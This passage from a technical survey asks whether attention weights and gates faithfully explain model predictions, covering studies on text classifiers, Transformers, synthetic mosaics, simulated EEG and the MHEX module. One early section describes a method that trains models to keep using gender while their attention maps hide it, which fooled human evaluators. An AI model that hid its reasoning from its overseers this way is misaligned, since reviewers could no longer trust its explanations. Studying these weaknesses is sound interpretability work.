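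In one task, the model had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to make gender a useful clue. In another, pronouns alone determined the label. In a third, they added an irrelevant sentence to each film review and forbade attention to the review itself. BERT in the last row is a pretrained Transformer:

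| Task and model | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary training: accuracy (attention on them) | With penalty: accuracy (attention on them) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician, LSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.7% (<0.01%) |
| Gender from pronouns, LSTM | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (<0.000001%) |
| Film sentiment, LSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 61.0% (0.07%) |
| Film sentiment, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.6% (<0.001%) |

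Except for the LSTM for film sentiment, these models kept their accuracy while their attention to the words they needed fell almost to zero. The trained models produce these weights themselves, unlike the weights that Jain and Wallace searched for.

The LSTM passes information from the pronouns to neighbouring words before the gate acts. When Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero after training, the LSTM model still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, while the accuracy of a model without an encoder fell to about 50%. The model without an encoder had compensated for the low weights by making the pronouns' vectors larger. Channel gates are hard to compare because they allow the same kind of rescaling.

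Pruthi and colleagues showed the highlighted biographies to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66% of the predictions made with ordinary attention and for none of the penalised model's. Yet they rated the penalised model's highlighting nearly as trustworthy, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00.

These experiments show that a low weight on a word is no evidence that a recurrent model ignored it. Attention may usually be less misleading than this, because ordinary training includes no such penalty.

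### Is attention a gate when there is only one text?

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, tried to reconcile the conflicting results by dividing tasks into two kinds. They start from a standard gating unit, which multiplies a transformed input by a gate computed from the same input:

output = f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

The gating formula becomes the attention formula for a single text if f leaves X unchanged, g(X) is c · tanh(WX + b), and a softmax replaces σ. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that the weights in such a model are merely a gate and "do not reflect the reasoning behind the model's prediction".

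With two texts, the weights also depend on q. If a passage states that Mary is in the kitchen and John is in the garden, the model must weight it differently for "Where is Mary?" and "Where is John?" Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention is essential in such tasks, so its weights can explain the prediction. To test this, they trained models with equal weights, and separately shuffled the weights of normally trained models. Multi30k is an English–German translation dataset, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation:

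| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights in training and testing | Weights shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, one text (accuracy) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 85.6 |
| Yelp reviews, one text (accuracy) | 66.7 | 66.2 | 58.9 |
| SNLI, two texts (accuracy) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| CNN questions, two texts (accuracy) | 63.4 | 32.6 | 8.6 |
| Multi30k translation (BLEU) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.6 |

They also asked people whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. People said yes for 84% of IMDb reviews and 98.5% of examples from bAbI, a set of simple question-answering puzzles. With the weights shuffled, the models still got 84% of the sampled reviews right, but only 24% of the bAbI examples. Only the bAbI model depended on the weights, although people found them sensible in both tasks.

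This is a useful warning about the earlier studies, because many of their tasks hardly needed attention. The explanation in terms of gates is less convincing. Attention with a query is also a gate, and the additive gate in Attention U-Net uses nearly the same scoring formula, with a coarse feature map supplying the query. Weights can also be informative when they gate a single input. Attention pooling on pathology slides works this way, and its ranking of patches predicted the effect of removing them better than chance.

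Making the weights equal causes a large drop on SNLI, to about a third, which is chance for three labels. In this model, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the first sentence's vectors, so the second sentence can influence the prediction only through the weights. Equal weights remove that influence. The model therefore depends on the weights, but this may be because they carry information about the second sentence, not because they mark the decisive words of the first.

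Jain and Wallace's correlations don't show the expected division between single-text and two-text tasks either. Attention agreed with gradients no better on CNN questions or SNLI, which both use two texts, than on most single-text datasets. But Vashishth and colleagues found that removing the word with the highest weight changed the output much more in two-text tasks, so the top word may be informative there even if the full ranking is not.

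Translation is another test, because attention clearly helps there. When Pruthi and colleagues penalised attention to the matching source words, the share of attention on those words fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, but BLEU fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. On an artificial task of swapping neighbouring words, the share fell from 94.5% to 0.03% and accuracy stayed at 99.8%. Some of these models attended one or two positions away from the right word, where the recurrent encoder had also stored the information. A model can therefore depend on attention even when its weights are concentrated on the wrong words.

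Whether a model needs its learned attention weights seems a better dividing line than how many texts it takes as input. Diabetes notes are single texts, but replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706, and the learned weights behaved as expected when the model found signs of the disease. Needing the weights is still only a precondition for reading them as an explanation.

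### Attention rollout in Transformers

Shuffling attention weights in BERT lowered accuracy even on tasks with a single input text. Vashishth and colleagues attribute this to self-attention, which computes a separate set of weights over all the tokens for each token. But every Transformer layer mixes information across tokens, so a weight in the last layer applies to a position that combines information from many words.

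Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input words. Each Transformer layer adds the result of attention to its input, so a token also keeps its old vector. Rollout assumes an even split between the two. If W is a layer's table of attention weights, averaged over its heads, and I is the table that assigns each token entirely to itself, then

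A = 0.5W + 0.5I

rollout for layer *l* = A_l × A_(l−1) × … × A₁

Multiplying the tables adds up all the paths from an input word to a position in the last layer. Take two tokens, "not" and "good", and two layers. In the first layer, "not" attends only to itself, while "good" gives 0.8 to "not" and 0.2 to itself. In the second, "good" gives 0.1 to "not" and 0.9 to itself:

| Shares for the position of "good" | "not" | "good" |
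|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, after the even split | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Layer 2, after the even split | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Rollout: 0.05 × (1, 0) + 0.95 × (0.40, 0.60) | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The raw weight of 0.1 in the second layer greatly understates the contribution of "not", most of which arrived through the first.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer Transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key". They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and ranked the words by the change in the output. For the last layer, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. The correlation was 0.70 for a related method, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from each word.

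The improvement did not carry over to DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, when it classified the sentiment of film reviews. On this task, the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout corrects for mixing between positions, but it ignores what the vectors contain and how the layers transform them. Its values are never negative, so, like raw attention, it cannot distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it.

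### Checking the direction of the effect

The faithfulness violation test of Liu and colleagues measures how often this matters. An explanation fails if removing its top feature changes the model's confidence in the opposite direction to the one that the score's sign implies. The table shows average failure rates. The Transformers answered questions about images, and the other models mostly classified text with recurrent or convolutional encoders:

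| Explanation | Other attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention rollout | – | 43.4% |
| Attention × gradient, last layer | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | – | 21.2% |

In the Transformers, raw attention and rollout did barely better than random scores. Multiplying attention by its gradient helped most, and both the sign and the size of the gradient contributed. On Yelp reviews, raw attention failed in 31% of cases. Multiplying it by only the gradient's sign reduced this to 16%, and multiplying it by only the gradient's size, which leaves every score positive, reduced it to 15%. Using both reduced it to 2%. A feature chosen by attention weight alone therefore often opposes the prediction or has so little effect that its direction is nearly arbitrary.

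But once the gradient is included, the result is a post-hoc attribution rather than a reading of the gate. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who question why researchers should worry about whether attention is faithful when post-hoc measures already exist. Raw weights are convenient because the model has already computed them, but the gradient takes only one more pass through the network.

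Some researchers still defend the raw weights as a partial explanation, and test them by measuring how predictions change when the text with the highest weights is removed. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does this with sentences, for a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of language models, gives another reason to run such checks. It examined instructions not to use a particular word, which models sometimes break. Where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average of 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it obeyed. "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These are averages over many heads and layers, so a few heads could still differ, but the average attention map does not indicate whether the model will follow the instruction.

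## Two experiments in which the relevant input is known

Nobody can say for certain which words in a film review a classifier ought to weight, but researchers who generate their own data can choose which parts of the input matter. In the first experiment below, one segment of each input determines the label, so researchers can easily check whether the gate picks out that segment. The second compares how a gate weights seven features of simulated brain recordings with the effect of retraining without each feature.

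### A label that depends on one segment

Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, first tried to score attention on ordinary photographs. They used a captioning model that weights 196 patches of an image for each word it generates. When the word named an object, they compared the weights with the box annotators had drawn around that object. The cosine similarity between the weights and the box averaged 0.54. Using only the 20 patches with the highest weights gave 0.43, and using 20 random patches gave 0.24.

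The weights therefore contain some information about where the object is. But 0.54 is only slightly higher than the 0.5 that a map with equal weights everywhere would score for a box that fills a quarter of the image.

Selective dependence classification is a task designed to provide a clearer standard. Each input is a mosaic of *m* segments. One segment, the foreground, comes from a distribution specific to its class and appears at a random position. The others are background segments, which all come from a single distribution unrelated to the label. The training data includes the mosaics and their labels but not the foreground positions. In the image version, each mosaic consists of nine small CIFAR-10 pictures. One shows a car, a plane or a bird, and the other eight come from the remaining seven categories.

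The model has two parts, a focus network f and a classifier g:

aⱼ = softmax of the scores f(x₁), …, f(xₘ)

z = Σ aⱼxⱼ

prediction = softmax(g(z))

This is a very simple form of attention pooling. As in the basic pathology models, the segments stay separate until they reach the gate, and no information bypasses the gate.

The score FT is the share of mosaics in which f ranks the foreground segment above every background segment. With nine segments, random scores would give an FT of 11%. FT depends only on this ranking, so a foreground weight of 0.12 counts as correct even if the other eight segments have 0.11 each.

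### Three ways to be accurate with the wrong focus

Pandey and colleagues found three ways a model can classify every mosaic correctly while its focus is often wrong. They illustrated each with 200 training mosaics of nine segments, where each segment is just a point in a plane.

The first illustration used three classes and linear f and g. The trained model reached 100% accuracy but an FT of only about 67%. It ranked the foreground first for two classes but often ranked it below the background for the third, treating that class as background.

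Some invented numbers show how this can work. Let every background segment be (0, 0) and let the focus score be x₁ + x₂. The classifier's scores are x₁ for class A, a constant 1 for class B and x₂ for class C:

| Class | Foreground segment | Focus score | Foreground weight | Each background weight | Weighted sum | Scores for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 4 | 0.87 | 0.02 | (2.6, 0.9) | 2.6, 1, 0.9 |
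| B | (−5, 1) | −4 | 0.002 | 0.12 | (0.0, 0.0) | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | (1, 3) | 4 | 0.87 | 0.02 | (0.9, 2.6) | 0.9, 1, 2.6 |

The model predicts B by elimination, when the weighted sum shows no sign of A or C. A focus function with a score of 4x₂ would be better, since it would rank the foreground first for all three classes. But the first solution already classifies every mosaic correctly, and the training loss depends on focus only through its effect on the predictions.

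FT counts every B mosaic as a failure, yet in this example the gate describes the model accurately. If we replace the B segment with a ninth background segment, the model still predicts B, so it did not use that segment. Pandey and colleagues warn that such a map might attribute the label "dog" to a patch of blue sky. The sky would make up most of the weighted sum, but the model would predict "dog" because no other animal was present, which a heatmap of weights cannot show. Pandey and colleagues do not report removing segments from their trained models. FT alone therefore cannot show whether a gate misrepresents its model or the model has learned another way to predict the label.

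Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that when a selector and a predictor are trained together, the selector can also encode the prediction in its choice of segments. In the example, passing on only background segments works as a code for B. They address this by evaluating selections with a separate predictor trained to estimate the label from any subset of the input. Given only the eight background segments, this predictor should assign each class a probability of one third, which would reveal the code.

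**A focus network that is too simple.** In the second illustration, no linear focus function could rank the foreground first for every class. For example, if three classes lie at the corners of a triangle with the background at its centre, a linear score that puts two corners above the centre must put the third below it. The trained model again reached 100% accuracy with an FT of about 67%, because the classifier compensated for the focus network's mistake. A more flexible focus network could fix this, but more training would not.

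A classifier can succeed without accurate focus. At the start of training, each of the nine segments has a weight of about 1/9. If the background segments are similar enough, even a ninth of the foreground segment shifts the sum by a recognisable amount. In the third illustration, which had six classes, a two-layer classifier learned to tell these sums apart while the focus network was still poor. Accuracy reached 100%, while FT levelled off at about 70%. The synthetic sets that Haab and colleagues used to test attention pooling had a similar weakness, since a plain average was enough to classify some of them.

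### Why training stops improving the focus

Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, found that the benefit of focusing more on the foreground fades as the classifier improves. They fixed the foreground's weight at a value α, trained only the classifier, and measured how much the loss would fall if α rose slightly.

In their simplest setting, the background adds nothing to the class scores. For C classes, the loss then works out as

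loss = log(1 + (C − 1)e^(−αμ))

where μ is the size of the classifier's weights, which grows during training. With three classes:

| Stage of training | μ | Loss at α = 0.5 | Loss at α = 1 | Benefit of perfect focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Late | 10 | 0.013 | 0.0001 | 0.013 |

Only the product αμ matters, so the classifier can compensate for a low foreground weight by increasing its own weights. Here the rescaling problem arises during training. Once the classifier has compensated, focusing more attention on the foreground hardly reduces the loss.

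Hard attention prevents this. During training, it classifies each segment separately and weights the losses by the gate values. At test time, it passes only the segment with the highest weight to the classifier. Background segments occur equally often with every label, so the classifier can do no better than chance on them. With three classes and α = 0.5, the average loss therefore cannot fall below 0.5 × log 3 = 0.55, and putting more weight on the foreground always lowers this minimum. Early in training, however, the classifier is still poor, so moving weight to the foreground hardly reduces the loss.

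Vashisht and Ramaswamy therefore began with soft attention and then switched to hard attention. They measured the share of cases in which the foreground's weight and the probability of the true class were both high. On mosaics of five CIFAR-10 pictures, this share rose from 37% with soft attention to 59% with the switch, and accuracy rose from 75.3% to 76.6%. On mosaics of twenty CIFAR-100 pictures, the share stayed at 67% and accuracy fell by about a percentage point.

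They also tried the method on social media posts that people had labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The share rose from 5% to 22% for a model with simple word vectors. The "true" segments in these posts are the words that annotators marked, so the method improved agreement with people, but not necessarily faithfulness.

### What sparser attention changed

When accurate models focused on the wrong segment, Pandey and colleagues noticed that the weights usually covered several segments. This gives users some warning, and it suggested that forcing the weights onto fewer segments might help. They compared the ordinary softmax with four alternatives:

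- An entropy penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows as the weights spread out.
- Sparsemax finds the set of weights closest to the scores that adds up to one, and sets low-scoring segments to exactly zero. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 1, 0 and 0, where a softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
- Spherical softmax squares each score and divides by the sum of the squares, which gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for the same scores.
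- Hard attention passes on one segment.

They trained on 30,000 CIFAR-10 mosaics of nine pictures and tested on another 10,000. In one version, the model averaged the pictures themselves. In the other, it averaged features from the sixth layer of the focus network. The last column for each version gives the average number of segments with a weight above 0.01:

| Weights | Pictures: accuracy | Pictures: FT | Pictures: segments | Features: accuracy | Features: FT | Features: segments |
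|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 4.2 | 95.1% | 86.2% | 4.7 |
| Entropy penalty | 94.8% | 80.0% | 3.5 | 95.4% | 83.6% | 3.6 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 1.9 | 94.2% | 85.5% | 2.5 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 2.6 | 95.1% | 91.3% | 4.8 |
| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% | 1.3 | 74.5% | 86.5% | 1.5 |

When the model averaged pictures, sparsemax and spherical softmax raised FT by more than 11 points without lowering accuracy, so the difference could not be seen from accuracy alone.

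Sparsity does not seem to be the reason. The entropy penalty made the weights sparser but left FT at 80%. With features, spherical softmax used as many segments as ordinary softmax but had an FT five points higher. Sparsemax used about half as many segments, and its FT was no higher than that of ordinary softmax. These figures are averages over at most three training runs, so small differences may be noise.

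In one result on a separate dataset of points in a plane, hard attention has a reported accuracy of 97.3% but an FT of 12.1%, about what random scores would give. These two numbers do not fit the method as described. If hard attention selects a background segment, the classifier receives almost no useful information, and with three equally common classes such cases can add at most 33 points to accuracy. An FT of 12% should therefore limit accuracy to about 45%. One of the two numbers probably comes from a different calculation, so the result may not show a failure of hard attention.

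### Tasks that require the right focus

The background did little harm in all three error modes, but it does more in a similar task studied in two theoretical papers. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) considers sequences in which one token determines a numerical output. A hidden direction k* identifies the relevant token, and that token's position along a second direction, v*, gives the output. Every other token has a random position along v*, so averaging the tokens buries the output in noise. If the relevant token can be anywhere in a long sequence, even the best linear predictor does no better than always answering zero.

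Marion and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a simplified attention layer finds both hidden directions. The proof requires a starting point that depends on those unknown directions. In simulations, random starting points also worked if the sharpness of the weights changed during training.

Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) showed in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* that softmax attention reaches the lowest possible error on this kind of task when its parameters match the hidden directions. Linear attention weights cannot reach that error.

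High accuracy is therefore better evidence of correct focus when irrelevant parts of the input interfere with the answer. It is very weak evidence when there are only a few categories and the background is uniform, as in the third error mode. The equal-weights comparison that Wiegreffe and Pinter used on text classifiers would distinguish these cases.

### A gate over seven features of simulated EEG

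Deshmukh and colleagues studied a gate that weights named features instead of segments. Their data were simulated EEG, the electrical signal that electrodes record on the scalp. They computed it from the Jansen–Rit model, a set of equations that simulates the activity of a small column of brain tissue. They varied four of the model's parameters: the strength of the connections between groups of neurons, the input from the rest of the brain, the time scale of the neurons' responses, and the strength of inhibition.

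A neural network then estimated a probability distribution over the four parameters from features of a simulated recording. Training used 32,768 recordings, each lasting three seconds and covering five electrodes.

The researchers summarised the signal at each electrode by seven features and standardised them to the same mean and variance. A small network took the seven features, averaged over the electrodes, and computed one gate value for each feature. The estimator received the features multiplied by their gate values. The researchers trained the gate and the estimator together on the same loss. The gate's squashing function was either a sigmoid or a softmax.

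For comparison, the researchers left out each feature in turn, retrained from scratch and recorded the drop in R², the share of the variation in the true parameters that the estimates account for. They did this with nine random seeds. The gate score in the table is the gate value times the absolute size of the feature, averaged over recordings:

| Feature | Drop in R² without it | Sigmoid gate score (rank) | Softmax gate score (rank) |
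|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 0.343 (7) | 0.094 (6) |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 0.349 (6) | 0.087 (7) |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 0.451 (4) | 0.123 (5) |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 0.471 (3) | 0.124 (4) |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 0.595 (1) | 0.126 (2) |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 0.594 (2) | 0.132 (1) |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 0.443 (5) | 0.124 (3) |

Leaving out total signal power lowered R² five times as much as leaving out any other feature, yet its gate score was the lowest or second lowest. The rank correlation between the gate scores and the drops in R² averaged −0.61 for the sigmoid gate and −0.56 for the softmax gate, and it was negative for all nine seeds.

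The gates came from reasonably good estimators, with an average R² of 0.791 without a gate, 0.792 with the sigmoid gate and 0.761 with the softmax gate. The estimators' stated uncertainty was also about right. The two kinds of gate produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.64, so the rankings were not random. A researcher who trained both might easily have taken this agreement as confirmation that the rankings were right.

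Both correlations are still −0.41 without total signal power, so that feature alone does not explain the disagreement. When the comparison also leaves out dominant frequency, the correlations are −0.30 and −0.33.

### How much of the reversal belongs to the gates

Part of the negative correlation arises because the score combines gate values with feature sizes. With raw gate values, the correlations weaken to −0.30 for the sigmoid and −0.21 for the softmax. Standardised features have the same variance, but their average absolute values can differ. For example, a feature that is −1/3 in nine recordings out of ten and 3 in the tenth has the same variance as one that is always 1 or −1, but its average absolute value is 0.6 instead of 1. A feature with an ordinary gate value can therefore get a low score because a few extreme recordings account for most of its variation.

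The softmax gate was also not very selective. If it weighted all seven features equally, each gate value would be 0.14. A standardised feature with a bell-shaped distribution has an average absolute size of about 0.8, so each score would be about 0.11. The seven softmax scores all lie between 0.087 and 0.132, so the differences behind the ranking are fairly small.

Retraining also understates features that others can replace. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, worked out by how much for linear regression. They compared retraining with shuffling a feature's values in the test data while keeping the model fixed. If β is the feature's coefficient and Δ measures how much the features overlap, from 0 to 1, then the square root of the increase in squared error is

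retraining: approximately β(1 − Δ)

shuffling: β × √(2 × variance of the feature)

A feature with a coefficient of 2 therefore scores 2 under retraining if Δ is 0, but about 0.4 if Δ is 0.8. The overlap does not reduce the shuffling score in this way, because the model is not retrained after shuffling.

The EEG features very likely overlap. Dominant frequency, spectral slope and the two Hjorth measures all describe how fast the signal varies. The sigmoid gate ranked dominant frequency and Hjorth mobility highest. If these two can replace each other, leaving out either one will worsen the estimates only slightly, even if the estimator relies heavily on both. Multiplying a whole recording by a constant changes its total power but none of the other six features, so they cannot fully replace the information total power gives about the signal's strength.

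Deshmukh and colleagues do not report how strongly the features correlate, so this explanation is untested. Leaving out two features at a time, as *iLOCO* (2025) suggests for correlated features, would test it. There are 21 pairs of features, and a training run took about three minutes on a laptop, so testing every pair with nine seeds would take under ten hours.

The benchmark also does not show what the gated estimators relied on. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes explanations of a particular model from explanations of the world behind the data. Someone refused a loan needs to know which features the bank's model uses, while a biologist wants to know which genes affect a drug's success, whichever model finds them. The paper compared two versions of SHAP and found that one worked better for the loan example and the other for the genes.

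Retraining without a feature is mainly a test of the second kind. It is suited to finding which EEG features provide information about the brain model's parameters, which is what a neuroscientist would usually want to know. Using the gates to answer that question would have led to a badly wrong conclusion about total signal power.

The benchmark does not directly test whether the gates were faithful to their own estimators. The researchers retrained seven reduced versions per seed, not seven for each type of gate, so they compared at least one gate's scores with losses in a different kind of estimator. Shuffling each feature in the trained gated networks would have been a direct test. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the gate as plausible but not faithful. Their benchmark does not establish that it is unfaithful, and they call it plausible because its rankings were consistent, not because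 people found them convincing.

### What carries over to larger networks

The numbers from these two experiments do not generalize to other settings. A model gets an FT of 67% simply by ranking the foreground correctly for two classes out of three. A correlation over seven features can change a great deal with the choice of features, and repeating the training with nine seeds does not add features to the sample.

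These errors can occur in any network with a gate and a later layer that can adapt to it, including convolutional classifiers and Transformers. Such networks also mix information before the gate and often have routes around it, which gives them more ways to reach the right answer with the wrong focus. How often this happens in practice has to be measured. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified existing datasets so that they knew which features mattered, and also found deficiencies in attention weights.

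The EEG gate most resembles a channel gate such as Squeeze-and-Excitation, which also computes its values from averages of all the features and is equally affected by rescaling. It is less comparable to spatial gates because rescaling affects them less.

We also should not expect gate values to run opposite to importance in general. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) reports a similar test on a detector of fake voices. The detector's attention module weights 13 layers of a frozen speech Transformer, using queries computed from handcrafted acoustic features. Won removed one layer at a time from the attention module, without retraining, and compared the increase in errors with the layer's attention weight.

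For replayed recordings of real voices, the correlation was +0.62, so layers with higher weights tended to matter more. For synthetic voices it was −0.28, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 13 layers. When Won resampled the recordings, the average correlation between attention maps was 0.99, but this stability did not show whether the weights were informative.

The difference matches how much the attention module helped the detector. The classifier also receives the plain average of the layers through a second route. When Won blocked the module's output and left only this average, the error rate rose from 2.00% to 2.76% on replayed voices but fell from 2.19% to 1.52% on synthetic voices. The weights predicted the effect of removing layers only where the module was helping. However, neighbouring layers contain similar information, so removing them one at a time may have hidden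 a relationship for synthetic voices. Won proposes removing them in blocks.

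## One gate module for ResNet and BERT: the Multi-Head Explainer

Most gates are designed for one type of network, but in *Multi-Head Explainer*, Sun and Liò (2025) proposed one module, MHEX, for both convolutional networks and Transformers. They tested it mainly on ResNet-18 and BERT. MHEX combines a gate with extra prediction heads, which are small classifiers attached to intermediate layers. Sun and Liò argue that Grad-CAM and SHAP miss fine texture in medical images, and present MHEX as improving accuracy and explanations. However, its explanation maps come from the prediction heads and do not show the gate values.

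### A channel gate with a spatial gate's name

If x is a layer's output and x_global is a feature map that adds global context, the gate computes

g = sigmoid(W₁ · average of (x + x_global))

new x = g · x

The average covers all locations in an image, so g has one value for each channel. Sun and Liò cite Schlemper and colleagues for this gate, but that paper's additive gate assigns weights to locations. The MHEX gate is closer to Squeeze-and-Excitation, which also turns channel averages into weights with a sigmoid.

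Unlike a standard SE block, MHEX has no bottleneck. The 0.69 million parameters it adds to ResNet-18, excluding the classifiers, match one full square matrix W₁ for each of the network's eight blocks. For 512 channels, this matrix has 262,144 parameters, eight times as many as a standard SE block.

In ResNet, the module sits between residual blocks. Sun and Liò recommend placing it at the connections where the network shrinks its feature maps. In BERT, it sits between a layer's attention step and its feed-forward step, which processes each token separately.

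### From features to a token's score

The prediction head in each module computes class scores as

scores = W₂W₁ · ReLU(x + x_global)

and averages them over the image or text. W₁ is the same matrix as in the gate, so training the head also changes the gate.

In pretraining, Sun and Liò add up the scores from all the heads and compute one loss from the total, so an early head's prediction can be uncertain as long as the total is right. They observed that early heads help mainly by ruling out some of the wrong classes. In fine-tuning, each head has its own loss.

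The product W₂W₁, which they call the equivalent matrix, turns features directly into class scores. It can therefore also score a single pixel or token. Take a head that separates business news from sports news, with two features per token and x_global set to zero. Let W₁ have the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and let W₂ have the rows (2, 1) for business and (−1, 2) for sports. Then W₂W₁ has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 3):

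| Token | Features | Business score | Sports score | Business score without negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oil | (3, 1) | 6 − 1 = 5 | −3 + 3 = 0 | 6 |
| prices | (2, 0) | 4 − 0 = 4 | −2 + 0 = −2 | 4 |
| record | (1, 2) | 2 − 2 = 0 | −1 + 6 = 5 | 2 |
| Average | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The gate multiplies W₁ by the average features, which gives (1, 1), and the sigmoid turns this into 0.73 for both features. The same two gate values apply to all three tokens, so they cannot explain why the map highlights "oil" and not "record".

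The token scores average to 3, which is exactly the head's score for business. Before any filtering, the map therefore fully breaks down what this head computes, much like the signed patch scores in Additive MIL. Each token score also has a sign and belongs to a particular class, unlike a gate value.

But according to Sun and Liò, only the final layer makes the network's prediction at test time, and the intermediate heads can be removed. An early head works like a probe, so changing its W₂ after training would change the map but not the prediction.

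This matters most for BERT, because none of the heads behind its map makes the final prediction. The map is a weighted sum over layers, but Sun and Liò include only three of BERT's 12 layers because they found that the tokens' features became too similar after the third. Earlier layers have mixed the tokens less, so a score there is easier to assign to one word.

### Filtering out negative weights

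For images, Sun and Liò filter the equivalent matrix before they draw the map. They multiply its negative weights by a constant α, for which they recommend values between 0 and 0.5. The last column of the example applies α = 0 to the token scores. The score for "record" rises from 0 to 2, although its evidence for and against business cancelled out. The scores average 4, which no longer matches the head's prediction.

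A second filter, called salience sharpness, keeps a weight only if the feature is specific enough to one class. If a feature has positive weights of 2, 1 and 1 for three classes, its shares of the total are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The recommended threshold is 0.1 to 0.3 above an equal share, which is one third here. With a threshold of 0.45, the feature would count only for the first class. A feature that supports several classes can still influence the prediction, but this filter removes it from the map.

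Sun and Liò chose these settings because the resulting maps had less background noise and looked sharper. This suggests that the maps are more plausible, but not that they are more faithful. Sun and Liò also argue mathematically that ReLU reduces uncertainty by lowering the entropy of the features, but the probabilities in their derivation add up to 1.5 instead of 1. Even a correct proof would not show that the discarded evidence was irrelevant.

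### Accuracy against borrowed baselines

The medical datasets in the table belong to MedMNIST, a collection of small images for testing classifiers. AG News contains short news articles on four topics.

| Dataset | With MHEX | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 70.57% | 69.75% |
| PathMNIST, colon tissue | 95.18% | 90.90% |
| OrganAMNIST, abdominal CT | 97.66% | 95.10% |
| BloodMNIST, blood cells | 96.66% | 96.30% |
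| TissueMNIST, kidney cells | 66.81% | 68.10% |
| AG News | 93.63% | 94.56% |

Accuracy rose on four datasets and fell on two. Sun and Liò trained their own baseline only for AG News, where MHEX did worse. The other baselines come from published reports, so the differences may reflect the training method as much as the module.

The medical baselines match those in *MedMNIST v2* (2021), which trained ResNet-18 on 28 × 28 images enlarged to 224 × 224 and does not mention pretraining. The networks with MHEX were pretrained on ImageNet.

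An experiment without MHEX suggests how much this can matter. In *Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification through a Benchmark Study*, Wu and Papież (2025) fine-tuned a plain ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, it reached 79.8% with enlarged 28 × 28 images, compared with 75.4% in *MedMNIST v2*. With original 224 × 224 images, it reached 86.1%. The 4.4-point difference from *MedMNIST v2* is slightly larger than MHEX's biggest gain, although Sun and Liò did not test MHEX on DermaMNIST.

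In *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection*, Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2024) also found an effect of image size across the whole collection. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 averaged 79.7% over 12 datasets at the smallest size and 86.2% at the largest. Sun and Liò do not state the size of their medical images.

The ImageNet gain of 0.82 points is also hard to attribute to the module. One of the paper's two training methods trains an already trained ResNet-18 for another 25 passes through the data, which might have helped even without MHEX. The module also adds about 2.6 million parameters during training to the network's roughly 11.7 million.

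### Confidence after masking

To test the maps, Sun and Liò masked the highlighted parts of each input and measured how much the model's confidence dropped. If p is the original confidence and p′ is the confidence after masking, the drop for one input is (p − p′)/p, or zero if confidence rises. They also defined two other metrics.

Soft Average Drop fades each pixel toward the image's mean brightness in proportion to its map value. For example, in an image with a mean brightness of 100, a pixel with brightness 200 and a map value of 0.3 becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. This avoids the artificial edges that blanking out pixels creates.

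Effective Average Drop multiplies the drop by a weight that depends on the share of the image that the map covers, a:

weight = 5a / (1 + 256a⁵)

The weight is 1 when the map covers a quarter of the image. It falls to about 0.5 when the map covers a tenth and 0.28 when it covers half. Higher scores are better on all three metrics. Layer-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each location separately:

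| Dataset and metric | MHEX | Grad-CAM | Layer-CAM | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, average drop | 0.428 | 0.152 | 0.125 | – |
| PathMNIST, soft drop | 0.208 | 0.118 | 0.107 | – |
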